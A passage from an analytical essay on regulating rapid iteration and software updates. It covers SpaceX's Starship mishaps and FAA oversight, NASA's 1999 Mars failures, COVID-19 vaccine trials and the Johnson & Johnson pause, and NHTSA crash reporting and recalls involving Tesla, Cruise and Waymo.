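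Standardisation therefore leaves the average loss unchanged and makes the worst case much worse. It also weakens the regulator. ASN and EDF could accept the loss of the four N4 reactors because these reactors made up less than a tenth of the fleet's capacity. If all 56 reactors had needed the same repair, officials would have had to choose between running damaged reactors and cutting off the power. A software update can spread a shared defect to every customer in hours, rather than the years it takes with reactors.

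### Falcon 9 and the customer's payload

SpaceX, founded in 2002, lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets, each for a different reason. Foust (2026) recalls in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that another failure could have put the company out of business. The fourth rocket reached orbit on 28 September 2008.

Its successor, Falcon 9, carries satellites, cargo and astronauts for paying customers. It had flown more than 500 times by the end of 2025. Two flights lost their main payload, in 2015 and 2024, and in 2016 a rocket exploded on the launch pad with a customer's satellite on board. That is fewer than one loss per 150 launches, a very good record for a rocket.

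SpaceX kept experimenting while it carried customers' payloads, and it chose experiments that could fail without harming the customer. A rocket's first stage, or booster, finishes its work for the customer a few minutes after launch, and other companies let it fall into the sea. SpaceX tried to land its boosters instead, and wrecked several before the first successful landing in December 2015.

Customers did bear the risk of weaknesses in the rest of the rocket. The 2015 failure destroyed supplies bound for the International Space Station after a steel part broke inside the upper stage. A NASA review criticised SpaceX for using an industrial-grade part without adequate testing. NASA was stricter about crewed flights, requiring SpaceX to complete seven flights of the final design without major changes before any astronaut could fly. NASA and the satellite owners understood these risks and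 had agreed to them by contract.

### Flying prototypes that may explode

Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is the largest ever built, at 124 metres. It has a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage usually called the ship, and SpaceX intends to recover and reuse both. SpaceX builds prototypes quickly, flies them and expects to lose some. When both stages exploded on the second flight, in November 2023, a SpaceX manager called it "such an incredibly successful day" because of the data (Scientific American, 2023).

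The reasoning is respectable, even if it sounds like an excuse. Nobody was aboard the rocket or depending on it to deliver anything. Sensors recorded the failure in detail, and another prototype was on the way. A company that tests an unfinished product on customers has none of these advantages. Its customers rely on the product, often don't know they are testing it, and may never report what went wrong. Prototype rockets do still put bystanders at risk, because they fly over people who have nothing to do with the test.

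The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for protecting those people. Its procedure for a failed launch, called a mishap, works roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the FAA licenses the flight and approves the company's plan for handling a mishap. It can also agree to exceptions, which are failures that the company thinks may happen and that would not endanger the public.
2. After the flight, the FAA decides whether a mishap occurred. It recognises nine triggers, including a malfunction of a safety-critical system, hazardous debris outside the planned area, and failure to complete the flight as planned.
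3. The company investigates under FAA supervision, then submits a report on the causes and the corrective actions it will take.
4. The FAA decides whether to accept the report.
5. The company can fly again once the FAA has accepted the report, or sooner if the FAA determines that a return to flight would not endanger the public. Either way, it must still meet the other conditions of its licence.

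Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) explains what triggers a mishap investigation, and Revill's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January ‘Mishap’ Investigations* describes the two ways to return to flight afterwards. On Starship's ninth flight, the loss of the booster fell under an exception to the triggers, so SpaceX had to investigate only the loss of the ship. The FAA had evaluated each exception before approving the launch, according to the statement in Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*.

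The procedure was most useful after Starship's first flight, in April 2023. The engines tore up the foundation of the launch pad and threw debris into the air. The rocket then veered off course and its automatic self-destruct system activated, but the rocket broke up only after what the FAA described as an unexpected delay. The delay was the most alarming part because the self-destruct system is the public's last protection against a stray rocket. In September, the FAA (2023) announced that the investigation had closed with 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad and more testing of the self-destruct system.

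The weakness is that the company investigates its own mishaps. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined this arrangement in *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). Of 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023, 50 (about 12%) ended in mishaps. The FAA may investigate a mishap itself but has always left the job to the launch company. GAO found that the FAA had no criteria for that choice and had never evaluated how well the process worked. SpaceX understands its rockets better than the FAA does, but it also gains from a quick return to flight.

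Companies also learn little from one another's failures. *GAO Wants FAA To Improve How It Investigates Space Launch Mishaps* reports that in 2010 the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons, but the companies declined to take part.

### Debris over the Caribbean

Starship lifts off from the south coast of Texas and climbs over the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. In 2022 the FAA predicted that the effect on air traffic would be "minor or minimal". ProPublica's *We’re Too Close to the Debris* (2026) used flight data, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what happened when three flights in a row failed in 2025.

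| | Flight 7 | Flight 8 | Flight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 January | 6 March | 27 May |
| Failure | Ship exploded over the Caribbean | Ship exploded over the Caribbean | Booster exploded over the Gulf; ship broke up over the Indian Ocean |
| Notice to pilots of the danger zone | After the explosion | 100 minutes before launch | Airspace closed before launch |
| Aircraft affected | At least 11 in the danger zone | At least 5 in the danger zone | One diverted, one held for 24 minutes |
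| Time until the FAA reopened the zone | About 86 minutes | About 30 minutes | Not reported |

After Flight 7 exploded, an Iberia flight with 283 people aboard was too low on fuel to wait for the airspace to reopen, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed the danger zone to land in Puerto Rico. Wreckage fell on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car, but injured nobody. Aaron Boley, a researcher whom ProPublica interviewed, said a 300-gram piece can be enough to destroy an airliner.

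The FAA cleared Flight 8 on 26 February, while the investigation of Flight 7 was still open. The agency had confirmed that the safety-critical systems had worked on Flight 7 and that SpaceX would carry out eleven corrective actions before the next launch. The Flight 7 investigation closed on 31 March, more than three weeks after Flight 8's ship had also exploded.

Waiting for the final report on Flight 7 might not have saved Flight 8, because the two ships failed for different reasons. *FAA closes investigation into SpaceX Starship Flight 7 explosion* explains that Flight 7's ship vibrated more strongly than SpaceX expected, which caused a propellant leak. Klotz reports in *FAA Closes One Starship Mishap Report, Another Still Pending* that Flight 8's failure began with faulty hardware in an engine. Flight 9's ship was lost to a third cause, a failed fuel component, according to The Spokesman-Review.

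A pause would have been more useful for learning about the debris. A SpaceX executive, Shana Diez, told a conference that the wreckage of Flight 7 had taken "hours" to reach the ground. The FAA had reopened the airspace after 86 minutes, and after Flight 8 it waited only 30. It relied on the US Space Force's assurance that all the debris had come down, but the Space Force had used computer models and had not tracked the debris in real time. SpaceX's own information was also incomplete. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) found that the company had used tourists' videos from cruise ships and a beach resort to count and track the pieces. The FAA refused to release the records that would show where the pieces fell.

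The FAA improved its precautions with each flight. For Flight 9, it closed a 1,600-nautical-mile corridor of airspace in advance and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. In effect, the regulator was also learning by trial and error, and its errors could endanger airline passengers.

Neither those passengers nor the islanders below had agreed to take part. The main pilots' union asked the FAA to suspend the tests after Flight 7. British officials asked for a different flight path or other precautions to protect Britain's Caribbean territories, and the FAA announced its conditional approval of Flight 9 the next day. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the agency's commercial space office at the time, said the risk had stayed within acceptable limits. Even fifteen flights without an injury to a bystander would show only that the chance of such an injury is below about 1 in 5 per flight, so his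 claim depends on the same uncertain models of falling debris. ProPublica reported that the FAA later warned airlines to carry enough fuel for delays around launches.

### Starship reaches orbit

Two successful flights in August and October 2025 ended the run of failures. SpaceX then introduced a new version of the rocket, and the failures resumed on a smaller scale. On Flight 12, in May 2026, the booster could not relight all its engines and hit the Gulf hard. The FAA required another investigation and closed it on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). Flight 13 took place the same month, and its ship came down so accurately that Musk said a launch tower at that spot would have caught it.

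Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first meant to reach orbit. A ship that breaks down in orbit may later fall almost anywhere, so SpaceX had said it would send the ship into orbit only if it was healthy. One of the ship's six engines shut down on the way up. The other five burned for longer and put the ship on a path that would bring it down safely without further action, as SpaceX explained in a summary reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026). SpaceX announced on its webcast that the ship would not go to orbit, but about ten minutes later the controllers decided to send it there.

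Foust gives reasons to view the controllers' decision more favourably than an outsider might, who could see relaxing a safety rule under the pressure of a historic launch as the normalisation of deviance. The failed engine had no further role in the mission, the controllers checked the engines that did, and they cut the flight from about six orbits to fewer than two. Still, "healthy" is a vague condition, and a list of the faults that rule out orbit would better help an engineer resist pressure on launch day.

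Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November and ended 22.5 hours later, when the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning ship for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster, but called off the attempt and diverted the booster into the sea (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026). The booster exploded (PBS News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026).

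At least eight of Starship's fifteen flights up to then had led to FAA mishap investigations. The FAA allows 25 flights a year from Texas, according to Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026), but SpaceX had never flown Starship more than five times in a year. More flights would bring more experience, but the public is also becoming more exposed, because ships returning to Texas come in over land. Before Flight 14, Musk said his main worry was a ship breaking up and dropping debris on people, after which "our popularity would diminish very rapidly".

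### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper"

NASA had also tried to work faster in the 1990s, with less success. Daniel Goldin, its administrator from 1992, wanted many small spacecraft built in a few years instead of a few large ones that took a decade, and he told engineers that some failures were acceptable. Howard McCurdy's history of the policy, *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), counted 16 missions, of which ten succeeded. One was Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars in 1997 for a fraction of what NASA had spent on its Viking landers. In 1999, however, four out of five missions failed, including an orbiter and a lander sent to Mars.

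Mars Climate Orbiter burned up or broke apart in the Martian atmosphere that September. Software written by the orbiter's builder, Lockheed Martin, reported the effect of the spacecraft's small thrusters in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigators assumed the figures were in newton-seconds. They therefore underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. After nine months of these errors, the orbiter passed about 57 kilometres above the surface instead of the planned 226.

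NASA's investigation board found that engineers had not adequately verified and validated this software, which ran on the ground and seemed less critical than the onboard software. The navigators had noticed months earlier that their numbers didn't agree, but they raised it informally and nobody followed up.

Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December. To save money, it had been built without a way to send data during its descent, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could only infer the most probable cause. It concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding had probably triggered the sensors that detect touchdown. The software would then have shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested the legs before launch, but with the sensors wired incorrectly, and they didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring. A separate review, led by the retired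 aerospace executive Thomas Young, judged that the two missions had been underfunded by at least 30%.

SpaceX also accepts failures, but it arranges to learn from them. NASA had launched the two Mars spacecraft within a month of each other, so the loss of one came far too late to change the design of the other. It had no spare to send and no data from the lander to study. Cheap tests on the ground were therefore the only chance to find the faults, but the teams had economised on them. The failures at least endangered nobody, and they affected only those who had chosen the risk and taxpayers, who lost money.

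### Vaccines: which steps overlapped

A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December that year.

Normally a developer tests a vaccine in animals, then in a few dozen people to check safety and dose, then in several hundred, and then in tens of thousands, half of whom receive a placebo. It builds manufacturing capacity once it expects the vaccine to succeed, and sends the regulator a complete file at the end. The process takes about a decade, much of it spent waiting, because nobody wants to pay for the next step before seeing the results of the previous one.

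In 2020 developers overlapped these steps. They ran some animal studies alongside the first human trials, combined trial phases into one continuous study, and sent regulators data as it arrived. They could also build on decades of work on messenger RNA and on earlier studies of vaccines against related coronaviruses. Widespread infection shortened the last stage, because a trial ends only when enough volunteers have caught the disease.

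The developers did not skip the large placebo-controlled trial:

| Vaccine | Volunteers | Cases in the vaccine group | Cases in the placebo group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 43,548 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 43,783 | 116 | 348 | 67% |

The FDA also required developers to follow at least half the volunteers for two months after their last dose, because most known serious reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks. It kept to this rule even though thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every day.

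Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked money but did not require anyone to accept weaker evidence about safety. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government committed more than $10 billion to six developers, mostly through advance orders. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for doses it had to throw away. One of the vaccines, from Sanofi and GSK, produced disappointing results in December 2020 and never reached American patients.

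The rush did cause trouble in the factories. At a Baltimore plant run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions, ingredients for another vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality tests caught the mistake before anyone received the doses. A congressional investigation in 2022 put the plant's total waste at nearly 400 million doses.

### The pause of April 2021

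About 22,000 people received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in its main trial. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to 1 person in 7,300. The authorities knew that rarer effects would appear only once millions had been vaccinated, and they had systems ready to collect reports of them.

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended halting use of the vaccine. Within two weeks of vaccination, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was 0.9 cases per million doses.

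Doctors had reported the cases through a voluntary system, which is usually a poor way to find anything so rare. It worked because the illness was so strange: the women had clots but also very few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, and a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding. European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. An earlier hint had come in October 2020, when Johnson & Johnson paused its trial after a 25-year-old volunteer had a clot of this kind. The trial resumed after eleven days because reviewers found no clear link to the vaccine.

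The agencies used the pause to tell doctors what to look for and to warn them that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might make this condition worse. They also searched for more cases. Within ten days they had found 15 among about 8 million doses, all in women, three of whom had died. An advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and on 23 April the vaccine returned with a warning.

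The first estimate turned out to be much too low. By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or 3.2 per million doses, and nine deaths, and it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, because the first six cases were consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.9 per million, but not 3.2. Much of the gap probably came from people vaccinated too recently to have fallen ill, and from cases that nobody had yet recognised.

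The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines sometimes cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. The CDC estimated about 41 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, more than ten times the rate of clots among Johnson & Johnson's recipients. Yet the inflammation took longer to find, because it was usually milder than the clots, it had other familiar causes, and few young men had been eligible for vaccination at first. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, half a year after the vaccines' release.

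### Criticisms of the vaccine programme

Some doctors thought the April pause was a mistake, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous than a one-in-a-million clot and the halt would frighten people. In a poll by the health research group KFF later that month, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe. But the United States had ample supplies of two other vaccines, so the pause was much less harmful than it would have been elsewhere. Hiding the cases to protect public confidence could also have damaged it much more when they came out.

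Other critics objected to the trials. In October 2020 Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, pointed out that they mainly measured symptomatic illness, so they were not designed to show whether the vaccines prevented deaths or stopped people infecting others. He was right about the design, and researchers had to answer those questions from later experience. Most trials also excluded pregnant women. Soon after authorisation, developers offered the vaccine to their placebo groups, which was fair to the volunteers but ended the best comparison for detecting harms that appear slowly. In 2021 the *BMJ* published a whistleblower's account of careless record-keeping at a contractor that ran a few of Pfizer's many trial sites. Those sites handled only about 1,000 volunteers, too few to change the main result.

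The trial volunteers had given written consent, and the first members of the public to be vaccinated had also chosen it. The people who took the risk usually stood to benefit themselves, unlike airline passengers under Starship's path. Vaccination became less voluntary later in 2021, when some governments and employers required it. American law also protected the manufacturers from almost all lawsuits over injuries. People harmed by the vaccines had to apply to a federal compensation fund, which had paid only a handful of claims by 2023.

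## Crash reports and recalls of cars updated by software

Officials could judge the Johnson & Johnson vaccine quickly because they knew how many people had fallen ill and how many doses Americans had received. American regulators usually learn about crashes of automated cars, but not how many miles such cars have driven in total. They also know less in advance than an aviation regulator does. US carmakers themselves certify that a new model meets federal safety standards, and none of those standards yet covers how well automated driving software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore depends on finding defects after the cars are in use.

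### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA distinguishes automated driving systems from Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, and needs no human driver. Waymo's robotaxis use one. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system and, despite its name, so is the company's more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD).

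Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered named companies, now 106 of them, to report certain crashes on public roads if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It relaxed the order in 2025. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. They now have five days. The current thresholds, from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), are:

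| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the car struck something, or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

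The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not yet confirmed the facts. If it later learns something important, it has until the 15th of the following month to update its report.

In May 2026 NHTSA kept these rules and sought approval to continue them for three years. Members of the public, state agencies and safety groups had suggested that companies also report near misses and total mileage, and that an independent party check the reports. NHTSA declined, saying that reporting near misses would add to the companies' paperwork and that the order was an early warning system, never meant for comparing companies. It can still ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation. It expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

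A few similar crashes can justify an investigation no matter how many miles the cars have driven, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order works reasonably well for deciding what to investigate. It is much less useful for deciding whose car to ride in, because a company whose cars send back detailed data will hear about more of its crashes than a company whose cars don't, and will look less safe as a result. Companies have also mislabelled the systems involved, reporting driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

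### From a crash report to a remote repair

When reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. If its concern grows, it begins an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Manufacturers often agree to a recall before then. If NHTSA doubts that a repair has worked, it opens a recall query.

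In any recall, including one by remote update, the company has to describe the defect to NHTSA, notify owners and repair the cars free of charge.

Many owners never take a recalled car to a dealer, a problem that remote updates largely solve. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 over the controls on Autopilot. It had updated 90% of them by its first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). British installers, who had to return to each house, had fully repaired only about 9% of the homes with faulty insulation. But Tesla's completion rate doesn't measure whether the updated cars crash less.

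### Whether Tesla's Autopilot recall worked

NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla's recall filing conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update made five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

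1. Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, a driver who overrode the steering by accident would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. Otherwise the car might keep its speed while the driver wrongly believed it was still steering.
2. Away from highways, Autopilot checked the driver's attention more strictly near traffic lights and signs.
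3. It also monitored the driver more closely just after activation.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. On two models, warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who had turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released separate updates for related problems without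 including them in the recall.

The 20 crashes prove that the update did not end the problem, but they can't be used to tell whether it helped, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked for the right figures, which were weekly Autopilot mileage for cars with the update and for cars without it. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the new controls on people, and whether it had predicted how many crashes the single-pull setting and the stricter checks would prevent.

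Even when the mileage is known, it could be unclear whether an update made cars safer. Suppose cars had 20 crashes before an update and 10 over the same distance afterwards. If the update had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Drivers who install updates late may also differ from those who install them at once, and other updates may arrive in the same weeks. Stricter warnings might even annoy some people into switching Autopilot off, and a count of Autopilot crashes would miss any crashes they then had while driving themselves. A fair test would therefore count every crash in the updated cars, whether or not Autopilot was on.

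Remote updates make a better test possible, because a manufacturer could choose at random which cars receive a repair first and compare them with the others until those are repaired too. Some owners would keep the defect a little longer, as in any staged rollout. Crashes are too rare to show much in a few weeks, so the manufacturer would have to measure something more common, such as how long drivers look away from the road. NHTSA's questions about weekly warnings and suspensions concern similar measures. The manufacturer would also need evidence that less time looking away means fewer crashes.

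The recall query appears to still be open more than two and a half years after it began, whereas Tesla installed the update in most of the cars within a few months.

### Tesla's other investigations

NHTSA's largest current investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and to warn the driver. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this software to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact.

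NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a fatal crash in November 2023 that Tesla reported on 27 June 2024. Tesla began work on an update the next day. It later concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. Tesla also said that limits in its data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks some may be missing from the count.

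The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for its definition of "regressions", a term that appears often in its internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is a case where a new version does worse at something than the old one did. A company that frequently updates its cars needs to look for regressions, because an update that improves average performance can still make some situations more dangerous.

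A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and examines whether FSD breaks traffic laws. In at least six cases, cars with FSD on ran red lights and hit other vehicles, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction. Other cars appeared to change into a lane of oncoming traffic with little warning. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to respond. This question is central for any system that depends on supervision, because even an attentive driver is a poor safeguard with only half a second to react.

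CBT News reports that NHTSA was also investigating whether Tesla had followed the crash-reporting rules. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate, four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated danger (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

Outsiders have trouble judging the remaining cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on federal records that NHTSA had published with redactions. A record that Autopilot or FSD was on doesn't show that it caused the crash, and the redactions may hide the details needed to determine whether it did.

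Tesla also runs cars without a driver to supervise them. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal standards (*NHTSA's Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification (2026)*). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*NHTSA's Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones (2026)*).

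### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it normally would after a minor crash. It dragged her about six metres at up to 7 miles an hour.

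Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the company's senior leaders knew about the dragging by the time of those meetings. The staff planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA and the update ten days later. The video that Cruise showed to journalists ended before the dragging began.

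Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had hit the woman first. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, so this conclusion about its motives deserves some caution. The account of what staff knew and did not disclose is more persuasive, because it embarrassed Cruise.

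The omission mattered because the dragging was the part of the accident that Cruise's software had caused on its own. Every Cruise car ran the same software, so officials needed to know about the fault to decide whether the other cars should keep driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By then, the cars had been driving for three weeks with a fault that could have led them to drag someone else.

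| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 cars to correct the software's response to a collision |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from California's Public Utilities Commission |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admits submitting a false report |
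| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi service |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, which was little compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing its permits and the trust of officials hurt Cruise far more. General Motors said it closed the service because of cost and competition, so the cover-up may not have been decisive, but Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public after the suspension.

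The rules still rely on companies to describe their own crashes. A longer deadline gives an honest company time to get the facts right, but no deadline stops a company from leaving out the most important fact. The independent checks that NHTSA declined to require in 2026 might have caught Cruise's omission sooner, though NHTSA argued that they would also delay the first warning.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

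Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has expanded in steps. In a new city it typically starts with a trained employee behind the wheel, then carries its own staff with nobody at the wheel, and then opens the service to the public. It opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It did not take public passengers on freeways until November 2025. By then it was preparing to enter seven more cities, including Las Vegas, Detroit and Miami, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

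Waymo publishes the strongest statistics in the industry. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo uses crash records to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, then compares that estimate with the number its own cars were in, including crashes that other drivers caused.

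The human figure is an estimate, partly because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo has used a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and raised the human figure to allow for them. An 82% reduction means 18 Waymo crashes for every 100 human ones. Without the adjustment, the 100 would fall by a third, and Waymo would still have about 73% fewer crashes.

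Other limits are harder to remove with arithmetic:

- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars with poor brakes. Waymo has not shown that it beats a sober, attentive person in a new car by anything like the same margin.
- Most of the miles were on city streets in places with little snow, so they provide much less evidence about freeways or northern winters.
- The total combines many versions of the software. A fault in the newest version would barely change an average built up over years.
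- Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate, the expected number over 270 million miles is only about three.

Waymo also does the analysis itself. Outsiders can check its crashes against the reports to NHTSA, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. Even so, a bias would have to be large to account for the whole 82% reduction, so Waymo's cars very probably have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the conditions where they have mostly driven.

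An injury rate says little, however, about dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone.

### A school-bus repair that did not hold

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past buses with their lights flashing. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report that a Waymo car in Georgia had failed to stop properly.

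Waymo wrote a repair and sent it out in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its internal safety board decided to hold a recall, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A recall usually comes before the repair, but Waymo had installed this repair in every car before the public heard of the recall, which is impressively fast if the repair works.

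The school district in Austin, Texas, had reason to doubt that Waymo's software updates had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. According to The Robot Report, the district told Waymo that five incidents had happened after the company assured it that updates would solve the problem, and asked it to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Some of the five cars may not yet have received the update, which was released in stages. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that its cars had about one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its repairs sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools.

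The district was asking about one particular danger, which Peña's statistic did not address, though the statistic may well be right. The incidents continued well after every car had the update. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, one of which involved a bus on a route for children with special needs.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. Those incidents prove that the repair was incomplete, but not that it had no effect, for the same reason that 20 crashes could not settle the Autopilot question. If the period before the repair included three months of school and the period after it included eight, an unchanged rate would put 73% of incidents after the repair. Growth in Waymo's fleet would raise that share further, as would a school district starting to look for violations.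 To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in each period.

Waymo could have tested the repair more directly by staging hundreds of encounters with stopped buses on a closed track, varying the lights, angles and road layouts. Butler and Finelli's million-year tests were for failures that almost never happen, and a fault common enough to lead to 12 citations in seven weeks should be much easier to reproduce. Preferably, Waymo would have kept its cars away from buses until it had the track results. Ordinary service could then reveal any situations the track tests had missed.

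### Restricting cars until a repair is ready

A company that operates its own cars can stop sending them where they have trouble, an option that a company selling cars mostly lacks. Waymo did this in 2026 when it found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no finished repair, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Another 2026 recall concerned software that might take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to an NHTSA notice.

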